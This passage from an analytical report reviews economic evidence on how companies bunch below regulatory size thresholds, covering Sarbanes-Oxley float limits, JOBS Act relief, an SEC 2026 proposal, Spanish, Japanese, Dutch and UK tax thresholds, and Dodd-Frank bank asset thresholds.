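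Weber and Yang conclude that small companies can avoid the threshold and still pursue profitable investments, by borrowing instead of selling shares. Borrowing more is risky for small companies, which already tend to have heavy debts and a higher risk of bankruptcy. But this threshold hinders growth less than one based on staff or sales, because a company that borrows $10 million can build the same factory as one that sells $10 million of shares. Borrowing doesn't lower a company's revenue, so an AI developer approaching a revenue threshold couldn't avoid it this way.

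### From 257 extra filings to 151

Dharmapala looked for bunching below $75 million in about 161,000 annual reports for 1993 to 2015. Standard financial databases don't record float, so he used a program to extract it from the reports. He left out companies with a float between $66 million and $83 million when he fitted the smooth curve.

Dharmapala found no bunching before the Act. In the 2016 version of his study, the curve implied 1,334 filings between $66 million and $75 million from 2003 on, and the actual number was 257 higher. The curve puts about 148 filings in each million-dollar step of float, so the extra 257 are as many as would normally fall in the $1.7 million above the threshold. He therefore estimated that companies near the threshold reduced their float by about $1.7 million on average. With further assumptions about what such a reduction costs a company, he estimated the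 net burden of attestation at $4 million to $6 million in total over the years a company might expect to stay below the threshold.

Companies clustered at two levels of public float, one just below $75 million and a larger group at $69 million to $71 million. Dharmapala suggested that companies were leaving a margin in case their share price rose before the test date. French firms that report 49 employees don't need such a margin, because they control the number they put on the form.

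The version that Dharmapala published in 2022 is considerably more cautious.

| | 2016 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Filings expected from $66 million to $75 million | 1,334 | 1,121 |
| Extra filings | 257 | 151 |
| Implied reduction in float | $1.7 million on average | up to $1.2 million |
| Estimated cost of compliance | $4 million to $6 million | none given |

He now left out 1,508 filings from companies that had probably crossed the threshold in the past. Most of these companies would have had to comply whether their float was $70 million or $80 million, so they had no reason to bunch just below $75 million. He also dropped the estimate of compliance cost, because it depends on the unobserved cost of managing float.

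The estimated timing of the bunching changed too. In 2016 Dharmapala thought that bunching had probably lasted until the end of the period. In the later version, 146 of the 151 extra filings date from 2003 to 2009 and five from 2010 to 2015. The estimate for 2010 to 2015 is precise enough to make more than 44 extra filings unlikely.

This decline came even though Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010, which gave companies more reason to stay below the threshold. The most likely explanation is that compliance became cheaper. Auditors and managers had gained experience by then, and a new auditing standard in 2007 aimed to lower the cost. Companies may also have worried less that regulators would impose further duties above $75 million. From 2012, many newly listed companies had their own exemption from attestation, so they could ignore the threshold.

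Even the smaller estimate of 151 extra filings below the threshold exceeds the number missing above it, which Dharmapala found to be only about 56. When he used the distribution from before the Act as the benchmark and scaled it so that the two numbers matched, the excess fell to 107 filings and the implied reduction in float to about $0.8 million.

### Several thresholds and a cost of 4.1%

Ewens and colleagues used bunching to estimate what three sets of rules cost companies. They compared the distribution of float in years when each threshold applied with that in other years. From the difference they inferred the marginal company, for which complying with the rules costs as much as staying below the threshold. They assumed that the cost of staying below is the cost of carrying too much debt, because companies near the thresholds had replaced shares with debt. They took their estimate of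 that cost from earlier research.

| Threshold | Relief below it | Years | Float of the marginal company without the rule | Yearly cost of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Shorter disclosures | 1994–2007 | $27 million | $26,000 |
| $75 million | No Section 404 duties, later filing deadlines | 2003–2007 | $95 million | $122,000 |
| $700 million | Several reliefs for newly listed companies | 2012–2018 | $838 million | $710,000 |

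Partly because they are net of any benefit to the company, these costs are lower than the figures companies give in surveys.

Ewens and colleagues adjusted the results for size to estimate the burden on other companies. For the median listed company, with a float of $102 million, they put the value of all future costs at 4.1% of its market value. This figure can be reproduced by scaling the $710,000 from the $700 million threshold down to $293,000 for a company of median size, then assuming that the company pays this every year forever, with a discount rate of 7%. The estimate is weak evidence about the $75 million threshold because it rests on newly listed companies near $700 million and includes benefits that an established company wouldn't use, such as sounding out investors before a share sale. By the same method, Section 404 and the earlier filing deadlines cost the median company $126,000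 a year, and all future costs from them come to about 1.8% of its float.

Ewens and colleagues estimate that the Act had little effect on whether venture-backed companies went public, though critics blame it for the fall in the number of listed companies. At a House hearing reported in Ho's *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*, Representative Ann Wagner asked whether the Act's most burdensome provisions were "merely discouraging companies from ever going public". Ewens and colleagues studied 21,066 venture-backed companies, of which 1,957 listed between 1992 and 2018. Their model implies that without the Act, the chance of listing in a given year after 2000 would have been 0.96% instead of 0.95%. The effect is small because 82% of these companies would have had a float below the exemption threshold when they listed.

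Removing all the measured costs would raise the chance to 1.4%, a large relative increase that accounts for only 7.4% of the fall in listing rates since before 2000. The study also found no sign that these costs drove companies off the stock market, perhaps because a listed company has already paid to set up its controls and can't recover the money by leaving. The study doesn't cover rules that apply to listed companies of every size, so it can't rule out a larger role for regulation as a whole.

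### Why little bunching doesn't mean low costs

Ewens and colleagues estimate that the marginal company gives up almost $20 million of float to stay below $75 million. Dharmapala's 2022 estimate is at most $1.2 million. The estimates seem to differ mainly because Dharmapala assumes that every company near the threshold is able and willing to respond, while Ewens and colleagues allow for some that aren't.

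If only one company in ten pays attention to the threshold and can adjust its float, Dharmapala's 151 extra filings would have to come from a range ten times as wide, and some of those companies would be giving up as much as $12 million. The small bulge in filings could therefore mean either that all companies care slightly about the rule or that a few care a great deal.

Converting forgone float into a cost adds even more uncertainty. In the model that Ewens and colleagues use, the yearly cost of staying below the threshold is proportional to (z − 75)²/z, where z is the float the company would otherwise have, in millions of dollars. A company that gives up twice as much float therefore bears almost four times the cost. With z at about 95, they get a cost of $122,000 a year. If z were 76.2, as Dharmapala's later estimate implies, and everything else stayed the same, the formula would give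 less than $600 a year. Yet in 2016 Dharmapala had used different assumptions to estimate a cost of at least $4 million from a reduction of just $1.7 million. Without direct evidence of what it costs to manage float, bunching at this threshold can't show whether the rule is cheap or expensive.

A rising market can also push a company that aimed for a float of $72 million up to $77 million, so some companies trying to stay below the threshold will appear above it. Until 2007, companies with a float above $75 million could also use a simpler form to sell new shares, which gave some companies a reason to cross the threshold. Ewens and colleagues estimate that this advantage was worth almost nothing to companies near the threshold.

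The two studies also differ on whether bunching has ended. For 2008 to 2018, Ewens and colleagues find enough bunching at $75 million to imply a cost of $156,000 a year. That estimate includes the cost of fuller disclosures, which had begun to depend on the same threshold. They count only companies that were below the threshold the year before, whereas Dharmapala also includes some that weren't previously in his data. This difference alone seems unlikely to explain why Ewens and colleagues find a substantial cost in roughly the years when Dharmapala finds almost no bunching.

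As in France, bunching can't show the costs at companies far above the threshold, because a company with a float of $300 million pays for the audit rather than keeping its float below $75 million.

### What investors lost

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that the exemption saved companies a total of $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But it also let some companies wrongly report that their controls were effective. The paper estimates that not fixing the problems lowered these companies' operating performance by $719 million. Their share prices also took longer to reflect the bad news, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

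Adding the two losses would overstate the harm. A delayed fall in a share price mostly moves money between investors, because those who sell before the news comes out gain what the buyers lose. The $719 million is a better measure of the loss to the economy, and it is still nearly twice the savings in audit fees.

But attestation costs companies more than audit fees, because they also spend staff time on it and hire consultants. If those expenses were as large as the fees, the total saving would be about $776 million and the exemption would roughly break even. The estimates by Ge and colleagues therefore show that the exemption had a substantial cost, but not whether it was a mistake.

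Shareholders of every exempt company benefited from lower fees, while the losses were concentrated among shareholders of the companies that misreported. Investors can't easily tell in advance which companies those are. Some exempt companies pay for attestation voluntarily, and GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the SEC consider making companies disclose whether they had obtained it. Disclosure would let investors judge the risk without forcing every small company to pay for attestation.

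Management's report may provide some of the same protection at lower cost. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compares companies with a market value below $150 million before and after 2007, when those under the threshold had to start publishing this report. The likelihood of material misstatements in accounts fell by more at the companies under the threshold than at small companies that already needed both the report and an auditor's opinion. Since 2007, American law has in effect graduated internal-control duties by size, requiring a management report from companies of every size and an auditor's opinion only from larger ones.

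## United States: five years of relief for newly listed companies

The exemption from auditor attestation lasts as long as a company stays small. In 2012 Congress added temporary relief through the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which spares newly listed "emerging growth companies" some duties for about five years. Congress hoped that delaying the heaviest costs would lead more companies to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO).

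A company qualifies if its revenue in its last financial year was below $1.235 billion. Congress set this cap at $1 billion and told the SEC to adjust it for inflation every five years. According to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), companies with this status accounted for about 88% of IPOs in 2024. An emerging growth company:

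- needs no auditor's opinion on its internal controls
- can list with two years of audited accounts instead of three
- can disclose less about executives' pay and skip shareholder votes on it
- can wait to adopt a new accounting standard until private companies must

The Act also lets these companies submit draft listing documents to the SEC confidentially and sound out large investors before an offering.

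The status expires on the last day of the financial year following the fifth anniversary of the IPO. It ends sooner if the company:

- reaches $1.235 billion in yearly revenue
- has a public float of at least $700 million at the end of its second fiscal quarter, once it has been reporting to the SEC for a year
- issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt within three years

Suppose a company whose financial year ends in December lists in March 2024 with a float of $500 million. It keeps the status until 31 December 2029 if it grows slowly, but loses it three years earlier if its float first passes $700 million in June 2026. The debt limit also makes it harder for companies to keep their float down by borrowing instead of selling shares, as those near the $75 million threshold did.

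### Did more companies list?

Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015) estimated in *The JOBS Act and IPO volume* that the Act led to 21 additional IPOs a year, an increase of 25%. They controlled for market conditions because companies list more readily when share prices are high. According to a summary of the study by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also titled *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume*, the number of IPOs in the two years after the Act was 50% higher in the United States but only 14% higher in other countries.

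Postponing duties was probably not the main reason for the increase. Dambra and colleagues credit the "de-risking" parts of the Act, which allow confidential drafts and early talks with investors, rather than the "de-burdening" parts, which reduce what a company must disclose. A biotechnology company that files publicly reveals its plans to competitors even if it then fails to sell its shares, whereas one that files confidentially can withdraw unnoticed. Consistent with this explanation, IPOs increased most among biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies. The study is therefore good evidence that confidential filing encourages IPOs, but weak evidence that phase-ins do.

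Other research is less favourable to the Act as a whole. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017) studied its first three years in *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public*. In an earlier version, covering IPOs up to April 2014, they found no increase in the number of listings. Dambra and colleagues studied nearly the same period, so their estimate probably depends on how they predicted the number of IPOs there would have been without the Act. Hanley (2017), in *The Economics of Primary Markets*, adds that IPOs later declined despite a strong stock market.

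A five-year delay also removes only part of the cost. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000 among 98 companies in the year they lost their exemption from attestation. If a company expects to pay this amount every year forever, the payments are worth $3.1 million today at a discount rate of 7%. Postponing them for five years reduces that to $2.2 million, a saving of 29%. At a discount rate of 20%, which might suit a fast-growing company that is short of cash, the saving is 60%. A phase-in therefore encourages a company to list more strongly when its owners discount future costs heavily.

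The relief may help companies more after they list. The SEC cites a 2021 study by Dambra and Gustafson, which found that newly listed companies with the relief invested more, especially in innovation.

### A discount for investors

Chaplinsky and colleagues found little evidence that the Act made listing cheaper. Companies with the new status paid no less in accounting, legal and underwriting fees. Those newly eligible for reduced disclosure also sold their shares at a larger discount.

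Economists call this discount underpricing and measure it by how far the share price rises on the first day of trading. If a company sells 10 million shares at $15 and they close at $18, the buyers have gained $30 million that the company could have raised. Investors who know less about a company may insist on a lower price. On a $100 million offering, one extra percentage point of underpricing costs $1 million, more than the $900,000 the five-year delay saves in the example above.

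The larger discount appeared only among bigger companies. The smallest had been entitled to similar reductions in disclosure since 2008, so the Act changed less for them. This pattern makes it harder to attribute the larger discount to a general change in the IPO market. But the Act may also have encouraged riskier companies to go public, and their shares would have sold at a larger discount anyway.

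Most eligible companies still chose the relief. Chaplinsky and colleagues conclude that these companies must have expected the benefits to exceed the costs. In the earlier version, they also found less underpricing at companies that stated clearly which reliefs they would use than at those that were vague. Some of the underpricing may therefore reflect uncertainty about future disclosure, which a company can reduce by committing in advance.

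### Does the deadline remove the cliff or move it?

A company can't postpone its fifth anniversary by staying small, so the deadline itself gives it no reason to limit its growth. But the ordinary size thresholds apply again once the relief ends. A company that reaches the anniversary with a float of $300 million and revenue of $95 million still needs no attestation, but it now has a reason to keep its revenue below $100 million, which the relief had only postponed. A company that has grown to $300 million in revenue by then passed the threshold while the relief still applied, so the threshold gave it no reason to limit its growth.

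The JOBS Act's five years begin at the IPO, whatever the company's size, whereas those under France's PACTE law begin when a firm reaches the threshold. A company that lists while small and first outgrows the ordinary exemption in its eighth year as a listed company therefore gets no time to adjust under the JOBS Act, because its relief has already expired.

The events that end the relief early also create notches. For young companies, the Act replaced the notch at $75 million of float with one at $700 million, where Ewens and colleagues found bunching.

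The notch at the revenue cap is probably small. If losing the relief costs a company $710,000 a year, as Ewens and colleagues estimated, and the company keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs $7.1 million of extra revenue to break even, which is 0.6% of the $1.235 billion cap. Companies that cross the cap later also lose less, because fewer years of relief remain, and by the fifth year there is very little left to lose.

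Losing the relief is harder on companies with almost no revenue. In a survey that the SEC cites, biotechnology companies that had lost the status estimated that attestation cost about $800,000, including consultants and staff time. Only four to seven companies answered each question, so the figure is rough.

### The SEC's proposal of May 2026

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed replacing five overlapping categories of listed company with two. "Large accelerated filers" would have to meet every requirement. All other companies would be "non-accelerated filers" and, for as long as they stayed in that category, would receive most of the relief that emerging growth companies now have. Emerging growth company status would remain in the statute but would rarely matter.

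Under the proposal, a company would enter the upper category only if it had reported to the SEC for at least 60 months and its float had been at least $2 billion for two consecutive years. The proposal was still pending at the end of October 2026.

The threshold for the upper category has been $700 million since 2005. As share prices rose, the proportion of companies above it grew from 18% to 35%. Raising it to $2 billion would reduce that proportion to 19%.

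The change would remove the notches at lower levels of float, but a company that crossed $2 billion would owe attestation, fuller disclosure and earlier reports all at once instead of in stages. The SEC acknowledges that some companies might deliberately stay below the threshold. If they did, more companies would escape the full duties than it estimates.

Still, the jump in cost would be small for companies of that size. The SEC estimates the outside professional costs of attestation at $202,500 a year. The present value of paying that amount every year forever, discounted at 7%, is $2.9 million, or about 4% of a $75 million float but only 0.14% of a $2 billion one. Even if attestation cost the larger company five times as much, the present value would be less than 1% of its float.

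The SEC estimates that the higher threshold would exempt 1,596 companies from attestation, about 60% of those that need it now. It puts the savings from the whole proposal at about $1.9 billion a year and the costs at only $73,960. That comparison is lopsided because the cost figure covers extra paperwork but leaves out any losses to investors from weaker controls or missing information.

The evidence on those losses is mixed. Emerging growth companies have to correct serious errors in their accounts more often than other companies, though they are also younger. A working paper that the SEC cites found no decline in the quality of internal controls or accounts after the 2020 exemption for companies with low revenue. The new proposal would exempt companies that are generally larger than those exempted in 2020.

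Georgiev (2026), a law professor who commented on the proposal, objects that Congress designed the relief as a temporary phase-in. The proposal would make it the permanent default for about 81% of companies, and a company that never reached $2 billion would keep it indefinitely.

The SEC would use the average share price over the last ten trading days of the second quarter instead of the price on a single day. A one-day jump would be less likely to push a company over the threshold. It would also be harder for a company to stay under the threshold by releasing bad news just before the test date, because the price would have to stay low for two weeks. But the SEC would still count the shares on one day, so a company could lower its float by buying back shares shortly beforehand. Averaging delays coverage very little, and the SEC does not estimate its effect separately.

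The table extends an example from the proposal to show how the two-consecutive-year test would work for two companies that have both been reporting for more than 60 months.

| Year | Float of company A | Full duties? | Float of company B | Full duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.9 billion | No | $1.9 billion | No |
| 2026 | $2.3 billion | No | $2.3 billion | No |
| 2027 | $1.9 billion | No | $2.5 billion | Yes |
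| 2028 | $2.1 billion | No | $1.9 billion | Yes |
| 2029 | $2.2 billion | Yes | $1.8 billion | No |

The test keeps one good year from triggering full duties and gives a company a year's notice before they begin. It also makes the upper category easier to leave. A company now enters that category at $700 million but generally has to fall below $560 million to leave it. Under the proposal, it could leave after two years below $2 billion. Companies would therefore have less reason to fear crossing the threshold.

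One drawback is that a company that keeps growing goes one extra year without full disclosure. Coverage also becomes less consistent. In 2028, company A has the larger float but must disclose less than company B. Perry, Walsh and Zepralka (2026) warn in *SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* that this could make similar companies harder to compare.

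As with the French rule, one low measurement restarts the count, so a company could avoid the duties indefinitely by dipping below $2 billion every second year. A company with a float of $2.05 billion would have to shed slightly more than $50 million each time, which might be worthwhile, but one with $2.5 billion would have to shed a fifth of its float, which would almost certainly cost more than the duties. Most companies' floats are fairly stable. The SEC found a correlation of 0.89 between one year's float and the next among companies now in the upper category, so ordinary declines would mainly help companies already close to the threshold.

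The revenue cap, the float test and the debt limit would no longer end the main reliefs during a company's first sixty months of reporting. A company could grow at any speed in that time without triggering the full duties, so this part of the proposal does the most to remove notches for fast-growing newcomers.

The five-year relief also causes the longest delays, and it does so for the largest newly listed companies. Suppose a company whose financial year ends in December listed in July 2025 with a float of $50 billion. It owes full duties for 2026 under the present rules, but would first owe them for 2030 under the proposal. *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026), a law firm memorandum on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that companies above the revenue cap would receive such relief for the first time.

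The SEC estimates that 1,146 companies would owe full duties under its proposal, compared with 1,234 if it kept the current 12-month reporting requirement. The longer period would exempt 88 companies, or 7% of those otherwise covered. They are a small share of listed companies, but each has a float of at least $2 billion. The SEC has asked for comments on whether the largest newly listed companies should have to comply sooner.

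## Spain, Japan and the United Kingdom: tax rules triggered by revenue

Borrowing can help a company stay below a public float threshold, but not a revenue threshold. To keep its revenue down, a company has to sell less, record less of what it sells, or move some of its sales to another company. Economists have found companies doing all three in response to tax rules.

### Spain: staying out of sight at €6 million

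Since 1995, a special unit of the Spanish tax authority has monitored firms that report more than €6 million in yearly revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold face the same tax rates and file the same information, but the unit has more and better-qualified auditors per firm. Crossing the threshold is therefore a heavy burden only for firms that evade tax.

*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015; final version 2018) studied the accounts of firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. In every year, more firms than expected were just below the €6 million threshold. Firms near the threshold lowered their reported revenue by an average of about €94,000, or 1.6%.

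That average includes firms that didn't respond. Between €6 million and €6.1 million, there were still about two-thirds as many firms as a smooth curve predicts. If those firms were unable to respond, the ones that did must have cut their reported revenue by at least €276,000. The actual number of firms matches the curve again at about €6.5 million, which puts the upper limit on the cut at €520,000, or 8.7% of revenue. Few firms stayed just below the threshold for more than two or three years.

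Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez tested whether firms just below the threshold were selling less or only reporting less by comparing spending on materials and wages, as shares of revenue, on each side of it. A firm that deliberately produces less to stay below €6 million is more productive than other firms with similar revenue, so it spends less on both for each euro of sales. A firm that hides revenue still buys the inputs for its full output, so both shares of its reported revenue look too high. But it may also misreport its costs, overstating materials to reduce its VAT (value-added tax) and profit tax, and understating wages to reduce its payroll tax.

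| What firms do to stay below €6 million | Materials share just above the threshold, compared with just below | Wage share just above, compared with just below |
|---|---|---|
| Produce less | Higher | Higher |
| Hide revenue only | Lower | Lower |
| Hide revenue and misreport costs | Lower | Higher |
| Actual figures | Lower (78% against almost 80%) | Higher (11% against 10%) |

The figures fit the third explanation, and lower output alone can't account for them, but they are weaker evidence of how the bunching firms got below the threshold. Reported taxable profit is about 5% of revenue below €6 million and 6% above it, even well away from the threshold, so closer monitoring seems to change what all the larger firms report. That would make the materials share fall and the wage share rise at €6 million even if the bunching firms had really sold less. The test is clearer evidence that firms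 lose the chance to misreport when they cross the threshold.

Other results support this reading. Bunching was about twice as strong in sectors such as metal manufacturing, which sell mostly to other businesses, as among retailers, restaurants and hotels. Business customers record their purchases, so extra auditors have more documents to check. Spain also offered small firms a profit tax rate five percentage points lower, with a separate revenue threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found no bunching at that threshold, which suggests that many firms feared closer inspection more than a higher tax rate.

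### Japan: one business, several companies

Japan introduced a VAT of 3% in April 1989. Under a VAT, a business charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it paid on its purchases. To spare smaller firms the record-keeping, the government let most companies with sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) assume that their taxed purchases were 80% of sales, so they paid 0.6% of sales in tax.

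This lowered the tax of any company that bought less than that. Suppose a company had sales of 500 million yen and purchases of 325 million. It would normally owe 3% of the difference, or 5.25 million yen. Under the scheme it owed 3 million yen, a saving of 2.25 million (about $15,000) that it lost entirely if its sales rose any further. A company with sales of 1 billion yen and the same ratio of purchases to sales could save 4.5 million yen a year by splitting into two equal companies.

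*The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2006), the working version of a 2009 article, compared the sales of about 14,000 companies in corporate groups in 1988 with those of about 16,000 in 1990. After adjusting for changes in industry, age and other characteristics, Onji found that the share of companies with sales of 400 million to 500 million yen had risen by 8.7%, while the share with 500 million to 1 billion yen had fallen by 5%. Splitting would produce this pattern, because a company with sales of up to 1 billion yen can divide into two that are below the 500 million yen threshold. Onji found no such shift between 1998 and 2000, when the threshold was no longer 500 million yen.

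Companies that sold less or hid sales could also have caused some of this shift, so Onji looked at 7,619 subsidiaries that groups founded between 1985 and 1998. Those founded in the first two years of the tax were 7.3 percentage points more likely than those founded before groups expected it to have sales below 500 million yen a few years later. Onji estimates that tax was the motive for founding 10.7% to 12.7% of the subsidiaries created between July 1988 and March 1991. A saving of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to lead groups, mainly smaller ones, to found a subsidiary.

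One trucking group, S-Line, founded a subsidiary in November 1988, as the tax bill was passing the lower house of parliament. The new company had the same address, telephone number and legal representative as an existing subsidiary. Their combined sales were 529 million yen, so a single company would have exceeded the threshold by 29 million. The group founded another company in 1990 and merged it into the older subsidiary in 1994, after the government had made the scheme less generous. Onji estimates that the three companies saved 14 million yen (about $93,000) from 1989 to 1991.

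Japanese law sometimes counted related companies as one firm, a form of affiliate aggregation, but the rule was easy to avoid. It applied only if the parent had set up the new company by contributing assets other than cash and related parties closely held the shares. Even then, the tax authority treated the new company separately in later years if it was in a different industry.

A rule that added up the sales of all companies under common control, as the US state AI laws do with affiliates' revenue, would remove most of the gain from splitting. But its effect would depend heavily on how the law defines control. S-Line's group held less than half of the new company's voting shares, although the same person represented the new company and every other subsidiary. A test based on who actually ran the companies would have shown a connection that a test based on a majority of votes would have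 missed.

Splitting seems to have done little economic damage. Onji estimates that it lost the government 22 billion yen in tax in 1990, only 3.4% of the cost of all the VAT reliefs for small businesses. A sensible company wouldn't split if the inconvenience outweighed the tax saved, so the waste should be no larger than the tax lost. Groups often separated their transport operations, which can run fairly independently of a factory.

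In *Tax-Motivated Firm Splitting*, Massenz (2025) objects that Onji did not test splitting directly and could not rule out other ways of avoiding the tax. Her study uses Dutch records that link companies to their owners. From 2009, Dutch companies paid 20% tax on their first €200,000 of profit and 25.5% on the rest. An owner whose company made €400,000 could save €11,000 a year by dividing the profit equally between two companies.

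Dutch groups of companies could file a joint tax return, but those that did received only one €200,000 allowance. After 2009, the companies with the most to gain from filing separately became less likely to file jointly. In 2012 the government abolished the €18,000 minimum capital for a new company, and the number of companies per owner then rose among those with the most to gain. Massenz found no effect on the businesses' total assets, employment or range of industries, so apparently only their legal structure had changed.

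The Dutch tax had a kink at €200,000, not a notch, so no company had a reason to stop growing there. But splitting still saved tax, since each new company received its own band of lower-taxed profit. Replacing a notch with graduated duties may stop firms from holding back their growth without stopping them from splitting. Preventing splitting requires a mandatory rule that counts affiliated companies together.

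### The United Kingdom: slower growth near the VAT threshold

British businesses must register for VAT once their yearly sales pass a threshold, currently £90,000. They then owe the tax on all their taxable sales, not only on those above the threshold. The median registered company in the study described below paid VAT equal to 11% of its sales, after subtracting the tax on its purchases. On sales of £90,000 that is £9,900 a year, although a business may recover some of it by raising prices.

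The notch is easy to see in construction. *The VAT cliff edge* quotes official figures for 2019/20, when 4,445 construction businesses had sales of £84,000 to £85,000 and only 1,425 had sales of £85,000 to £86,000.

*Small Firm Growth and the VAT Threshold* (Liu, Lockwood and Tam, 2024) measured the threshold's effect on company growth using the tax records of companies with sales between £10,000 and £200,000. Small companies tend to grow more slowly as they get bigger, so comparing those near the threshold with smaller ones would exaggerate its effect. The paper instead compared companies with similar sales at different distances from the threshold, which was possible because the government raised it from £58,000 to £81,000 between 2004 and 2014. For example, a company with sales of £59,000 was £1,000 below the threshold in 2005–06 and £22,000 below it in 2014–15.

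Growth began to slow when sales came within about £22,000 of the threshold, and close to it the slowdown reached 2 percentage points a year, compared with average growth of 7%. Companies that passed the threshold didn't catch up, and their growth stayed below normal until their sales were at least £22,000 above it. Liu and colleagues calculate that with a threshold of £50,000, a typical company that starts with sales of £20,000 would be 6.2% smaller after 15 years than with no threshold, and 16.7% smaller after 30. These projections extend well beyond the 11 years of data.

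The estimates have changed between versions of the study. In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues put the slowdown at about 1 percentage point and found weak evidence that firms caught up by growing faster after crossing the threshold. A version from early 2024 also put the slowdown at about 1 point but no longer reported evidence of catching up. The latest version again reports weak signs of it for sole traders and partnerships. There is good evidence that growth slows near the threshold, but the size of the slowdown and whether the loss is permanent are less certain.

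Costs also grew more slowly near the threshold, which suggests that companies were really doing less business. To fake this, they would have had to understate both sales and costs, which Liu and colleagues consider unlikely because suppliers and employees would have to cooperate. Splitting a business could produce the same pattern, though, because moving half of it to a second company reduces both sales and costs in the first.

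A survey for the tax authority, which Liu and colleagues cite, suggests that splitting is a small part of the explanation. One in five unregistered businesses near the threshold admitted taking steps to stay below it. Of those, 10% had split the business, while 47% had closed or stopped advertising, 21% had turned down work and 16% had asked customers to buy the materials themselves.

These businesses may account for much of the slowdown. Companies that eventually crossed the threshold showed no visible drop in growth as they approached it. But companies that cross have often had a run of good years, which could hide a real slowdown. Liu and colleagues reproduced this effect with simulated data.

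Simpler duties above the threshold seem to help. Companies slowed down less if they were in the flat-rate scheme, which lets small registered businesses pay a single percentage of their sales and keep fewer records. The type of customer matters too. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues found in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* that almost half of the companies below the threshold register voluntarily. Registration lets a company reclaim the VAT on its purchases, and business customers can usually reclaim the VAT it charges them. Companies that sell mainly to consumers have less to gain from registering and are more likely to bunch.

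### Would companies with hundreds of millions in sales respond in the same way?

Under-reporting depends most on weak auditing. The Spanish firms wanted to avoid closer checks, and French firms could report 49 employees because hardly anyone checked. An outside audit may not be enough to prevent under-reporting, since Spanish law already required many firms with revenue above about €4.75 million to have one. But a company with hundreds of millions in sales usually has more thorough auditors, and investors who want to see high revenue. It would struggle to hide sales for long, though it could still delay a contract from December to January.

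Whether a firm splits depends less on its size than on how the law counts affiliates. The companies Onji studied belonged to groups with listed parents, so splitting isn't confined to tiny businesses, although the smaller groups responded most. A large company's lawyers can set up subsidiaries cheaply, but if the law counts all the subsidiaries together, the company would have to give up control of part of its business to get below the threshold.

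The British slowdown is the hardest of these results to apply to large companies. The median company in the study had two employees and wasn't growing. An owner who is content with the company's income can turn down work for the rest of the year, but a company with outside investors would struggle to justify that. The cost of crossing the threshold is also unusually high. A duty that took 11% of sales would cost a company with revenue of $500 million $55 million a year.

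Fast growth would weaken the effect further. With the threshold at £90,000, a business whose sales grow by 5% a year takes about ten years to get from £22,000 below it to £22,000 above. One that doubles every year takes less than nine months, so it has little to gain from waiting.

Large companies respond to revenue thresholds. Multinational groups with revenue above €750 million must tell tax authorities how much they earn, how much tax they pay and how many people they employ in each country. Hugger (2019) found substantial bunching just below €750 million after this rule took effect, especially among types of company that could adjust their revenue more easily or had more to lose from reporting. The threshold applies to the revenue of the whole group, so a group can't avoid the rule by creating more subsidiaries. The bunching doesn't show whether groups moved sales between years, sold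 off parts of the business or actually grew more slowly.

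## United States: bank rules that rise with assets

A bank's failure can hurt its depositors, other banks and the wider economy, and the damage usually grows with the bank's size. American law therefore adds duties as a bank's total assets rise. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, added sets of duties at $10 billion and $50 billion. In 2018 and 2019, Congress and the bank regulators replaced much of the jump at $50 billion with several smaller steps, so economists can compare a single jump with graduated duties in the same industry.

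### What began at $10 billion and $50 billion

Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the main changes for a bank that passes $10 billion:

- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator that Dodd-Frank created, begins to examine the bank, using a manual of 924 pages.
- The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, caps the fee that the bank can charge a shop for a debit card payment at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price.
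- The bank had to run a yearly stress test, which forecasts its losses in an imagined recession, and publish the results.

A bank with more than $50 billion in assets also had to meet tougher requirements for capital (shareholders' money, which can absorb losses) and liquidity (cash and assets that it can sell quickly if depositors want their money back). Every year it had to write a plan for closing in an orderly way if it failed.

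The fee cap applies to all of a bank's debit card payments once it crosses the threshold. Gelinas (2017), in *Reforming Obama-Era Financial Regulation*, summarises a study by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, who found that the average fee on a $38 payment fell from 44 cents to about 24 cents under the cap. A bank that handles 100 million such payments a year would lose $20 million. Kay and colleagues estimated that the large banks lost $4.1 billion in fees but recovered 90% of it by charging their own customers more. Liberty Street Economics cites another study, in which Fed economists estimated the loss at about $10 billion a year even after allowing for higher charges elsewhere, so the cost of the cap is unclear.

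Each duty has its own measure of size. The stress tests depended on average assets over the past four quarters, while the Bureau takes over only after four consecutive quarters above $10 billion (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022, *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*). The fee cap depends on assets at the end of the calendar year, so a bank with $10.2 billion in assets in November could keep its full card fees by selling $300 million of bonds before 31 December.

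### Waiting below $10 billion

Liberty Street Economics counted banks with assets of $9 billion to $11 billion in each quarter. In roughly the five years before Dodd-Frank, 48% of these observations were below $10 billion, compared with 77% in the five years after it. The share of banks just under the threshold that crossed it and stayed above it for the next four quarters fell from 15% to 7%. There was no similar change between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

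In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the two thresholds increased their assets and lending more slowly than other banks and charged higher rates on commercial loans. One explanation, which Gelinas reports, is that a bank near the threshold charges more for any loan that might push it over. Another is that these banks were making riskier loans.

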